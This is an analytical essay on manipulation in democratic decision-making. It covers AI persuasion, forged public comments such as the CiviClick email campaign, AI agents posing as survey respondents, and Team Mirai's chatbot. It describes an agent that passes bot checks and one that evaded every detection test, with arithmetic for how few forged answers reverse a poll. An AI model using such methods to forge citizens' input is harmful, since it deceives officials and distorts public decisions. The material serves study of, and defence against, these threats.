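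All four writers condemn the deliberate falsehood, but it fits Sunstein's definition less well than the others. If the company gives the pensioner a false fare table, she may carefully work out how much she would save, deliberating as well as anyone could but with the wrong numbers. Sunstein treats lies as an overlapping wrong because they deny people the chance to decide in light of the relevant facts. In *Manipulation* (2025), he writes that liars are often thieves who take things such as people's money or votes without their consent.

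The accounts also agree that a person who sincerely believes a false claim does not manipulate anyone by repeating it. That is a sensible judgement about the speaker, but the pensioner votes for plan B whether or not the speaker believes the claim. Whether someone manipulated her is therefore a separate question from whether her vote expresses her values.

Definitions of manipulation conflict most often when the speaker is a chatbot. A campaign might tell an LLM to win votes, know that some of its claims will be false, and not bother to check them. Nobody intended any particular falsehood, so it is hard to find the intention that Noggle, Sunstein, and Susser and colleagues all require. Christiano's broader category of "objective" manipulation covers processes that exploit many people's flawed reasoning when those who start them at least welcome the result. It would include a campaign that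 is happy to gain votes from its chatbot's mistakes.

### When false beliefs change the vote

A simple test shows when a false belief separates a vote from the voter's values. Let *v* be what she values, *b* what she believes about the options and *t* the truth about them, and let *c*(*v*, *b*) be the option she chooses with those values and beliefs. Her vote expresses her values if

*c*(*v*, *b*) = *c*(*v*, *t*).

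A vote expresses the voter's values if she would have voted the same way had she known the facts. She can therefore be wrong about something she does not care about, such as the colour of the new buses, and her vote will still express her values.

With true beliefs, plan A wins by 600 to 400. If 150 of the 600 fare-minded voters come to believe that B is cheaper, B wins by 550 to 450, even though only 400 people would want it if they knew the fares. Those 150 votes fail the test and the other 850 pass. Changing 101 votes would have been enough for the company to win by 501 to 499.

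This injury is the easiest of the three to establish, because it requires only that there is a truth about the fares and that voters have it wrong. It does not depend on any theory of manipulation or on where the voters' values came from. Elections often depend on claims that are harder to check. If the company says plan B will bring shoppers back to the town centre, transport economists may disagree about whether it will, and then nobody can say with confidence what *c*(*v*, *t*) would be.

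### When values change

Suppose instead that everyone knows the correct fares, and a speech about hospital cleaners who wait an hour for the night bus convinces 150 of the 600 that frequency matters more. Plan A again loses, 450 to 550. Every vote now passes the test, because all 1,000 voters chose the plan that serves what they care about.

The ballots are identical in the two cases, so officials could not tell from the count whether the town had changed its mind about what matters or had misunderstood the fares. They would have to ask voters more questions:

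| | 150 voters have false beliefs | 150 voters have changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for plan A | 450 | 450 |
| Votes for plan B | 550 | 550 |
| Say that low fares matter most | 600 | 450 |
| Know that plan A is cheaper | 850 | 1,000 |
| Would switch to A on learning the correct fares | 150 | 0 |

Real answers would be harder to interpret. In the Swedish choice-blindness experiments, people defended opinions they had never expressed, and some came to hold them. A voter who chose plan B because she thought it was cheaper might similarly say afterwards that she had always cared about frequency.

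The cases can also overlap. If the company invented the cleaners, the 150 voters' new priority is based on a false belief. They know the fares, and their votes match what they now care about, but they might care most about fares again if they learned the truth. The test would therefore have to cover both what they would value and what they would choose if they knew the facts.

Even if the cleaners are real, people may wonder whether the new values belong to the voters or to the company. Susser and colleagues approach this question through autonomy, which requires both competence and authenticity. A person is competent if she can deliberate and act on her reasons, and her choices are authentic if, on reflection, she can endorse them as her own. She need not examine every decision, but if someone asked, she could give a rough account of her reasons and stand by it.

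The open speech easily passes the test, because the pensioner knew the speaker wanted her vote and could take that into account when deciding how much the cleaners should matter to her. Suppose the company had instead paid for a chatbot to slip true stories about stranded cleaners into its conversations with her about recipes and grandchildren. She might end up with the same values and the same vote, but she would never have had the chance to ask why she kept hearing about cleaners.

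One way to check whether the values are hers is to tell her what the company did and see how she reacts. She might be annoyed but still glad to know about the cleaners, or she might feel that the company had tricked her. Sunstein says that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often a sign of manipulation.

Another check is whether her new priority still depends on the reasons for it. If she cares about frequency because cleaners wait an hour, she should care somewhat less if the hospital starts running its own minibus. If no fact about the cleaners would affect how much she cares, the stories may have changed her without giving her a reason.

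Noggle's account is less helpful here because it defines manipulation by the speaker's state of mind. Two politicians could give the same speech about the cleaners, one because he thinks the town neglects them and the other because his pollster told him it would work. If the second thinks the cleaners' wait should not affect the decision, only he is acting manipulatively. But both audiences heard the same words and had the same opportunity to think about them, so it would be strange if one audience's new values were authentic and the other's were not.

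Noggle is more helpful on emotions, which can change a vote without changing any belief or lasting value. He describes a man who reminds his partner that she might lose her job so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully in an argument about where to spend the holidays. On the morning of the vote, a campaign could similarly send 150 voters who care most about fares a picture of a frightened woman at a dark bus stop. By the weekend they might care most about fares again. Their votes would express what mattered to them for a few hours, but the town would have plan B for years. This resembles a false belief more than a change of values, since the voters would soon wish they had voted differently.

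A government should nevertheless be very reluctant to discount votes because it thinks the values behind them are inauthentic. The fares can be checked against a tariff table, but there is no comparable record of what the pensioner really cares about, and a government that lost a vote would always have a motive to say that someone had manipulated the voters. Doubts about authenticity are better grounds for regulating campaign conduct before a vote than for overturning the result.

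### When one side can persuade more people

Suppose the company tells no lies and hides nothing. It offers every resident a conversation with a chatbot that makes the case for frequent buses, while plan A's supporters can afford only a notice in the library. The chatbot convinces 150 residents, and A loses by 450 to 550 again. Every voter has true beliefs and can explain and endorse her vote. Plan A's supporters could still complain that the company had far more say than they did.

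Christiano's theory explains this complaint. He holds that citizens should have equal shares of political power, and that voting rights supply only part of it. The rest is "informational power", which includes the ability to understand and spread political information. If everyone already knew everything relevant, equal votes and equal rights to speak and stand for office would be enough. But a person with a vote and little understanding of the options is like someone who owns a car but does not know how to drive or where to go.

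Most people have good reasons not to learn more. The pensioner's vote is one of 1,000 and will rarely decide anything, so it makes little sense for her to spend a week reading about bus contracts. She relies mainly on what Christiano calls free information, which people pick up at school, at work or from friends without looking for it.

He illustrates the consequences with an imaginary society of Employers and Employees. Employers need to understand law and politics to do their jobs, and they discuss both with other Employers. Employees follow orders at work and talk mostly to one another, so they learn less about politics and get less practice at judging conflicting sources. A misleading message is therefore more likely to work on them, even though they are no less intelligent. Since richer people also pay for most political communication, the same group has more power to send messages and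 more protection against them.

Christiano would give workers more say in running their workplaces, strengthen unions and perhaps give citizens vouchers to fund associations that speak for them. He cites studies finding that union members know more about economic issues than other people in the same jobs. He also suggests requiring online platforms to show people a range of opinions. He calls the argument extremely speculative. The union studies do not show that better-informed workers are harder for an AI to persuade. Chatbots could also narrow the gap he describes, by patiently explaining the bus plans to an employee who would once have needed a well-informed friend to do so.

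Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, make a more general case for looking at power. They argue that objections to AI-driven influence are stronger when they concern the structure of society than when they concern how one party treats another. This fits the honest chatbot well, since none of its conversations wrongs the resident involved. The objection is to an arrangement that lets one company hold 1,000 of these conversations while its opponents can hold none.

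Unequal results alone do not show unequal power, however. If both sides could reach everyone and plan B's supporters had better arguments, a shift of 150 votes would be a debate working as it should. The injury is the unequal chance to be heard. Unlike the other two, it does not stop anyone's vote from expressing her values. The company has wronged plan A's supporters as fellow citizens, including those who never changed their votes.

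### Causes, rivals and small effects

One objection is that all values have causes, so it is arbitrary to single out the ones that come from campaigns. The pensioner cares about fares because she grew up poor, which she did not choose either. Schumpeter thought politicians manufacture much of the popular will, and Disch thinks creating constituencies is part of a representative's job.

Susser and colleagues accept that nobody forms values alone, and they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's description of an autonomous person as only "part author" of her life. They distinguish manipulation from ordinary social influence because manipulation is intentional and, online, precisely aimed at individuals. Their example of social influence is a girl discouraged from a technical career by people who think women are better suited to other work. She has suffered an injustice, but not targeted manipulation.

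This reply separates online manipulation from upbringing, but it does not show that values from an unfair upbringing are any more authentic. A more convincing reply is that causes differ in ways that matter to the voter, since some give her reasons she can examine and others work only while she is unaware of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers the analogy of a man on a crowded train, who cannot avoid bumping into people but is not therefore entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse every deliberate kind. The objection also does not address the harm from false beliefs, because plan B does not serve the pensioner's concern for fares, wherever that concern came from.

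Others would say that competition solves the problem. If each side honestly persuades a quarter of its opponents, plan A loses 150 supporters and gains 100, so it wins by 550 to 450. The result stands, although the margin has halved from 200 votes to 100. More generally, if both sides persuade the same share *s* of their opponents, plan A's lead is

200 × (1 − 2*s*).

If both sides persuade the same share of their opponents, the larger side loses more people than it gains, but the result reverses only if that share is more than half. A rival campaign also makes the company's task harder. Without opposition, the company needs to persuade just over a sixth of plan A's supporters. If plan A's campaign persuades a quarter of plan B's supporters, the company needs to persuade just over a third of plan A's.

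Competition between rivals with similar resources is a strong defence against unequal power, but a weaker one against falsehoods. Plan A's supporters can correct a false poster, but they may never find out what a chatbot told someone in private. They might also spread falsehoods of their own. If they convince 150 frequency-minded voters that plan A has more buses, while the company convinces 150 fare-minded voters that plan B is cheaper, A wins by 600 to 400. True beliefs would have produced the same result, but 300 people have voted against their own values.

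The third objection is that persuasion changes too few votes to matter. The experiments on AI persuasion give this some support, since the effects of conversations mostly faded and a covert chatbot had almost no effect. Sunstein also warns against trying to eliminate manipulation. He says it appears in every political campaign, and that regulating it in general would do far more harm than good.

Christiano replies that small effects add up. In his example, a recommendation that makes each person very slightly more likely to buy something leads to 10,000 purchases among 10 million people. (He gives the increase as ".001 percent", but 10,000 in 10 million is 0.1 percent, or one in 1,000.) How much this matters in a vote depends on the margin. Among 1,000 voters, one switched vote would not change the outcome of a 600 to 400 split, but six would reverse a 505 to 495 split.

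The objection shows that most votes probably still express the voter's values after most campaigns, but not that attempts at manipulation are harmless. Susser and colleagues classify Cambridge Analytica's practices as manipulative, even though nobody knows how well they worked, because the firm set out to exploit individual voters' weaknesses without their knowledge. They also argue that a person can be manipulated and still choose what she would have chosen anyway. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. Voters may feel the same about their votes, although an election that produces the right votes for the wrong reasons is still much better than one that produces the wrong votes.

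### Persuasion that repairs a vote

If false beliefs can lead people to vote against their values, accurate persuasion can correct this. Suppose a chatbot shows the correct fares to the 150 people who think plan B is cheaper, and 100 of them accept the correction. Plan A's vote rises from 450 to 550, and 100 more ballots reflect what the voters care about. The chatbot has changed people's preferences between the plans, so the election elicits their values more accurately.

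Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested this kind of persuasion on beliefs about election fraud. Before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Each participant described a claim, and an AI checked it and argued against it in conversation. One version of the AI tailored its information to the claim, and the other also appealed to the participant's values. Both versions left participants less confident in their claims than either a control conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong.

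The comparison with the simple statement suggests that people responded to the explanation, not just to learning that somebody disagreed. The two versions of the AI did not differ significantly in their effects, so appealing to values added little if anything to the facts. People with the strongest beliefs in fraud changed the most. That is encouraging, but people at the top of a scale have the most room to move down, and extreme answers tend to be less extreme when people are asked again.

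Beliefs about fraud can affect votes in the same way as beliefs about fares. Someone who values fair elections and thinks that one party stole the last one has a good reason to vote against that party. If the party did not steal it, she punishes the party for something it did not do. Correcting her belief lets her vote express her concern for fairness. But becoming less confident that the election was stolen may not change her vote, since she may have many other reasons to prefer the opposing party.

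None of the four accounts would call an open and honest fact-check manipulative. It gives people reasons, and it moves their beliefs towards what the fact-checker thinks is true. Noggle would count it as a kind of counselling. But whoever runs the fact-checker also chooses which mistakes to correct, and that choice can change the result without a single false statement. Suppose that both campaigns have misled 150 people, and that the company behind plan B then pays for an accurate chatbot that discusses only how often the buses run:

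| | Votes for plan A | Votes for plan B | Votes against the voter's own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the facts | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Each campaign misleads 150 people | 600 | 400 | 300 |
| The chatbot corrects only the beliefs about frequency | 450 | 550 | 150 |
| The chatbot corrects the beliefs about fares too | 600 | 400 | 0 |

The selective chatbot halves the number of people who vote against their own values. Each person it talks to is better informed and casts a vote that serves her better, yet the town adopts the plan that most residents would reject if they all knew the facts.

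## Can officials be misled about public opinion without changing anyone's mind?

If the council decides by counting comments, the company behind plan B can get its plan built without persuading any residents. Suppose the council invites comments instead of holding a vote, and all 1,000 voters comment honestly, 600 for plan A and 400 for plan B. The company then sends 300 comments for B under invented names. The council counts 600 for A and 700 for B, and builds B. No resident has changed their mind, and A would still win a vote 600 to 400.

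The residents' views did not change, so the only error is in the reported view *r*. The company has still persuaded the council, which now has a false belief about what residents want.

A council that received 1,300 messages from a town of 1,000 voters ought to suspect forgery. But usually far fewer people write, so fewer forged messages are needed and they are harder to spot. If one voter in 20 comments, the council gets 30 messages for A and 20 for B, and 11 forged messages supporting B would put it ahead.

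Forged input, meaning comments, survey answers or messages attributed to citizens who did not write or approve them, is older than LLMs. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, asked for comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe the response in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. An organised campaign against net neutrality produced more than 8 million comments, and one student who supported net neutrality used a script to produce 7 million. Only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. This repetition made it easy for officials to see that something was wrong, but an LLM can avoid it by wording every message differently.

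### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against two rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The agency regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, and it estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

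Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired a firm called CiviClick to generate the emails, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. CiviClick advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described contacting more than half a million people in the region from a database of advocates. Klink did not say who paid for the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules.

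The emails would still be genuine if the people named on them had read them and agreed to send them, whoever wrote the text. Agency staff had reasons to doubt that they had. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several others carried different people's names but came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the people named and got five replies. Two people confirmed that they had sent the emails, and three knew nothing about them.

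Three of the five replies pointed to forgery, but five replies are too few to give a good estimate of how many of the 20,000 emails were forged. Even if the five people were a random sample of the senders, the share of forged emails could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample. People who found that someone had misused their names may have been more likely to answer, or people who had never heard of the agency may have deleted its message.

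| Question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Did the emails come through CiviClick? | Yes. Agency records and staff confirm it, and Klink and Clevinger both took credit for the campaign. |
| Did the people named approve them? | Two confirmed that they did, and three said they had no knowledge of them. Nobody has established how many of the rest did. |
| Did AI write them? | Unproven. Early reports implied that it did, but Clevinger later denied that CiviClick used AI in this campaign. |
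| Did they decide the vote? | Unproven. Agency insiders thought they almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said they "made the ultimate difference". |

Klink made that boast in a sponsored article, where he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. But the rules would have passed if two board members had switched sides, so the emails did not need to influence many people. *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, a first-hand account of the meeting on Legal Planet, reports that many members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One said that some of his constituents were ready to run him out of town.

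He may well have heard that from real constituents. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many objected to the cost. Klink says almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge if it penalised gas appliances.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, reported the request in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Nobody had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote that month. The agency never definitively concluded that AI had generated the comments, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public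 Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

Two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails from a CiviClick campaign for a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. In the Bay Area, a software company that uses AI sent regulators at least 85 letters about a rule to phase out gas water heaters, and staff later recommended a one-year delay. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid for the letters. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter as the campaign against the rule, but the council did not answer questions about how it used the money.

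### Would a legislator notice?

Kreps and Kriner ran a field experiment in 2020 to find out whether American state legislators would treat AI-written letters differently from human ones. Student assistants wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators and compared how often the student-written and AI-written ones got a reply.

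Kreps and Kriner report for Brookings that response rates differed by just 2% overall. The rates were virtually identical on gun control and health care. The AI letters did slightly better on education, though this could be chance, and worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but only by about 4%.

A reply is weak evidence that a legislator believed a letter, because an office that answers everyone would reply anyway. The students' letters did not come from ordinary constituents either. The experiment therefore shows that AI can imitate constituents about as well as a paid human can, and for far less money, but not that either kind of letter changes how anyone votes.

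The experiment is also six years old. GPT-3 made mistakes that newer models would rarely make, such as having "Rebecca Johnson" introduce herself as a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious. But legislators now have much more reason to be suspicious, so a repeat of the experiment could come out either way.

Kreps and Kriner point out that letters used to be informative partly because they took effort to write. A resident who spent an evening writing to the council about the night bus probably cared a lot about it, which a yes-or-no poll would not show. AI removes much of that effort, even for sincere people. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets a citizen register an objection to housing projects and then automatically sends it to every project under review. If she objects to 50 projects this way, all 50 comments express her real opinion, but they don't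 show that she cared enough to write 50 times.

### Survey answers from nobody

Officials who distrust their mail can commission a poll. In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) described polls as "mostly immune", at least for now, to manipulation with AI-generated content. Westwood (2025) gave a strong reason to doubt this in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*.

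Westwood built an AI agent that completes online surveys while posing as a person. It receives a random profile, including age, education, income and home state, and remembers its earlier answers so that later ones fit. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard questions meant to catch bots and careless people. Its answers also made sense together. The rents it reported rose with income, and when posing as an 88-year-old, it said it spent no time at children's sports because its children had grown up. Someone could instruct it to push a poll towards a chosen result. A pollster who receives these responses does not know that no real people gave them, unlike a researcher who openly polls simulated citizens.

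It takes surprisingly few forged answers to reverse a close poll. If 1,000 people answer and split 520 to 480, then 41 forged answers put the losing side ahead by 521 to 520. If they split 600 to 400, it takes 201. In general, if a share *p* of *n* people support the leading side, the number of forged answers needed for a tie is

*n*(2*p* − 1),

and one more reverses the result. The polls that are easiest to reverse are therefore the close ones, where officials may most want to know which side is ahead.

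Showing that an agent can do this does not show how often it happens. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person. Some tests were useless because real people often failed them, and the researchers kept five that worked. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every commercially available AI agent given simple instructions failed at least one.

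They then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed a test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some who failed may have been real people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so the figures are not exact counts of AI agents.

A study by Prolific itself found less of a problem. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others have overstated their case. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their letter, which discloses that one of them works for Prolific and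 another used to advise it. Both prevalence studies suggest that the risk depends heavily on where a pollster finds respondents.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent whose designer knew all the detection tests in advance. The tests never detected it, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1. They reasonably conclude that nobody could make a living this way. But someone trying to influence a poll doesn't need to make a profit, and 41 responses would cost only about $255, so cost is poor protection against political forgery. The bigger obstacles are probably getting the platform to accept 41 accounts as different people and learning the tests beforehand.

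### Genuine signatures

A campaign can also give officials the wrong impression without forging anything. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform. The researchers told the AI to persuade people to sign without revealing this aim. A comparison group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the form.

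Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. They raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

They also increased support for the petitions, but the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few versions to compare, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected.

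The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people make a concrete plan to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose among all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did.

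A jump in signatures may therefore mean that more of a plan's existing supporters have signed. Suppose bus plan A has 600 supporters and plan B has 400. Each plan has a petition, and 10% of its supporters sign, giving 60 signatures for A and 40 for B. The company's chatbot then talks to all of plan B's supporters and raises the share who sign to 30%. Plan B now has 120 signatures, twice as many as plan A. Every signature is genuine and every signer wants plan B, but the number of people who support each plan hasn't changed.

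It is hard to blame the chatbot for this if it was honest with people, since getting supporters to act is a normal part of politics. The council makes the mistake if it treats the petition as a poll. The 120 signatures are good evidence that at least 120 people want plan B, but not that B is more popular than A.

The experiments may overstate how easily a campaign could do this. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk with the AI, and signing a petition takes little effort.

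### Counting the wrong people, or counting them wrongly

A version of this problem arises in the philosophy of AI, where some researchers want advanced AI systems to follow society's values, derived from the values of individuals. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that the result depends on standing (whose values count), measurement (how the system finds out what those values are) and aggregation (how it combines them). Anyone who wants a particular result can interfere with any of the three.

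The same analysis applies to a council. In every row of this table, 600 residents want plan A and 400 want plan B:

| What goes wrong | Example | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | The company adds 300 invented residents | 600 | 700 |
| Standing | The council accepts only online replies, which excludes 300 supporters of A and 50 of B | 300 | 350 |
| Measurement | The form asks whether hospital cleaners should keep waiting an hour for a bus, and the council counts each "no" as support for B, including 150 from people who want A | 450 | 550 |
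| Aggregation | Five districts of 200 voters each choose a plan, and the council draws the boundaries so that B wins three of them by 101 to 99 | 2 districts | 3 districts |

In the last row, the other two districts contain 303 supporters of A and 97 of B, so B wins although only 400 of the 1,000 voters want it. This is gerrymandering, one of Baum's examples.

Only the first row involves forgery. A council could defend using online replies as cheap and using districts as fair to different neighbourhoods, even if it chose these methods because they favoured plan B. Baum warns that designers may pick "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". Asking residents which method they prefer does not solve this, because the council would first have to decide whose answers to count and how to combine them.

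Citizens can misreport their own views too. In the earlier example with seven voters, a Borda count gave *b* 9 points, *a* 8 and *c* 4. If two of the four voters who like *a* best pretend to like *b* least, *b* drops to 7 points and *c* rises to 6, so *a* wins with 8. Baum cites work by Gibbard and Satterthwaite showing that, under common conditions, no voting system can remove the incentive to vote tactically.

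Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that changes the combined values in the direction the actor wants. The term therefore covers teaching ethics and campaigning for women's right to vote, and Baum thinks some manipulations are good. Baum's category of measurement includes both asking loaded questions and changing what people value. Combining these hides a difference that matters to the council. It can correct for a loaded question by asking a better one, but that would not reverse a change in values.

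### Checks that keep people out

Baum also imagines AI systems with standing, whose owners could outvote everyone else by copying them. California has addressed a simpler form of this problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) summarises a bill that excludes AI systems from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in several open-government laws. The bill became law on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy (2026), a site that tracks legislation.

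A privacy group, Oakland Privacy, and a free-speech group, the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they objected that it puts up barriers to taking part without doing much about fraud. They have a point, because officials still have to work out which comments came from AI, and people can forge comments without it. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI in the heater campaign, a rule about AI would not have applied to those emails. A rule that is too broad could also exclude people who use AI to write their own comments, and committee staff proposed amendments to protect them.

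Software that detects AI-written text has a similar weakness. Kreps and Kriner cited an accuracy of nearly 90% in 2023. If a detector were right about 90% of both the forged and the real messages in the bus town, it would remove 270 of the 300 forged ones and leave A ahead by 540 to 390, but it would also throw out 100 messages from real residents.

Identity checks deal with forgery more directly, and the South Coast agency is considering a system that requires human verification for every comment. But such checks can discourage the people online comments were supposed to help. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told Planning Magazine that these people include carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. Fear of personal data leaks may also keep some people from commenting.

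Checks that deter some groups more than others can do as much damage as the forger. Suppose a check blocks all 300 forged messages but also deters 30 supporters of B and 250 supporters of A, many of them pensioners who struggle with the website. The council then counts 350 for A and 370 for B.

Hickler suggests asking only for a postcode, which residents can easily provide, but a forger with a mailing list could too. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and community feedback, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. This would protect a resident who doesn't want the bus company to know what she wrote, though she would still have to trust whoever holds the records.

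A random sample avoids much of the problem because officials choose whom to ask. A forger can send as many letters as he likes, but his invented residents won't be on the list officials draw from. *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that AI is a much greater threat to surveys when respondents can volunteer than when researchers select them in advance, and that the threat almost disappears when interviews are face to face. If the council picked 200 of the 1,000 voters at random and all of them answered, its estimate would usually be within about six points of the true 60% for plan A.

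In practice, many people do not answer. If the sample contains 120 supporters of A and 80 of B, but half of A's supporters and four-fifths of B's reply, the council hears from 60 supporters of A and 64 of B. Visiting people at home would probably raise the response rate, but it is expensive.

A sample also cannot replace everything that comments do. People in a sample answer the question the council thought to ask, whereas anyone who writes in can point out that plan B's route misses the clinic. It would make sense to use a sample to estimate how many residents want each plan, and comments to find out why. The council could then give the point about the clinic the same weight whether one person made it or 20,000 did.

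This would remove most of the reward for forging messages, but it would also weaken real movements, which have always relied on numbers to get officials' attention. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that as AI comments multiply, all comments become less credible. At least two people confirmed that they had sent their letters to the South Coast agency about gas heaters, and the agency would have ignored them too if it had thrown out the whole batch.

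## Can one system listen to citizens and persuade them without mixing the two?

A council that cannot trust its mail could have an AI system talk to residents directly. To find out what residents think of the bus plans, the system would usually have to explain the plans and answer questions about them. It would then inform residents and collect their views in the same conversation, and whoever runs it may care which plan residents choose. A Japanese political party has built such a system. Ordinary chatbots do something similar when voters ask them whom to vote for.

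### Team Mirai

During his 2024 run for governor of Tokyo, the software engineer Takahiro Anno used an AI avatar that answered 8,600 questions from voters, according to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025). He finished fifth among 56 candidates. The following year he won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament as head of a new party, Team Mirai.

Before the lower house election of February 2026, Japan's Team Mirai party offered voters a chatbot that it advertised as a "manifesto that speaks for itself". The chatbot explained the party's proposals and collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions, as Schneier on Security's *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* reports. The party's "AI Interviewer" asks people about their experience of an issue, challenges their thinking and shows them how their views compare with the party's platform.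 People have spent about 8,000 hours with it since 2025.

The cost of living was the biggest issue of the election. Many voters wanted quick relief, and the major parties promised to cut the sales tax. But Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, reports that a significant minority of those who gave feedback doubted the tax cuts, partly because the tax pays for social programmes. Team Mirai sided with this minority and proposed to keep the tax, give families a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. It won 11 seats with nearly four million votes, almost 7% of the total and more than double its target.

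It is hard to know how much the chatbot contributed to this. Wichers thinks it helped the party find voters no one else represented. Schneier on Security says Team Mirai "maintained" its position after reviewing dozens of suggestions, which implies the party might have run on the same policy anyway. An ordinary poll could also have found the sceptics.

The people who made suggestions had often just heard the party explain its policies, so their suggestions may reflect their views after some persuasion. Neither account measures how much the chatbot changed those views. This matters little to a party that wants to know who will support it after hearing its case, but it would be a serious problem if the government treated the 6,000 suggestions as evidence of what the Japanese public thinks about the sales tax.

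Team Mirai later published parts of the chatbot's code, which contained a list of "NG words" (for "no good") that limited what the chatbot would say on some issues. Wichers says it is unclear whether the party knew about these word restrictions. The chatbot also ran on Anthropic's model Claude, which has limits of its own. A word list may have an innocent purpose, such as stopping abuse, but it can distort elicitation without persuading anyone. If a chatbot will not discuss a subject, voters will probably make fewer suggestions about it, and the party may conclude that few people care about it.

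### Chatbots as voting advisers

A voting adviser asks for a person's views and then recommends a party or candidate. Websites such as Switzerland's Smartvote do this by comparing voters' and candidates' answers to a questionnaire. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on Smartvote data showing that seemingly small choices about the questions, their weights and how similarity is measured can substantially change the recommendations.

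Suppose two candidates are standing for the bus town's council. The pensioner agrees with the first about fares, and with the second about parking and library hours. If all three questions count equally, the website recommends the second candidate by two points to one. If fares count three times as much, it recommends the first by three to two. Adding a second parking question, on which she again agrees with the second candidate, then produces a tie. The website records her answers correctly each time, but its designers' choice of questions and weights affects which candidate it recommends.

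A questionnaire's designers can at least publish its weights, but a chatbot has no fixed formula, and its recommendation may depend on which web pages it finds. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the last week of the Japanese campaign. They sent 36,300 requests from invented voters, each with a gender, a region and an urban or rural home. Most of these voters also stated a view on one of 12 issues and called it their most important policy. The models had to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties.

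A voter's policy view changed the recommendation far more than gender or home area did. Voters with left-wing views often got the Japanese Communist Party, even on issues where two other parties were equally left-wing. The table shows how much stating each view raised the chance of that recommendation, compared with stating no view:

| View stated by the voter | Smallest change among the five models (points) | Largest change (points) |
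|---|---|---|
| Ban political donations by companies | +33.8 | +99.7 |
| Be cautious about a new espionage law | +56.8 | +91.8 |
| Keep the constitution's peace clause | +37.3 | +98.4 |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | +9.2 | +47.8 |
| Accept more foreign workers | −6.9 | +5.5 |
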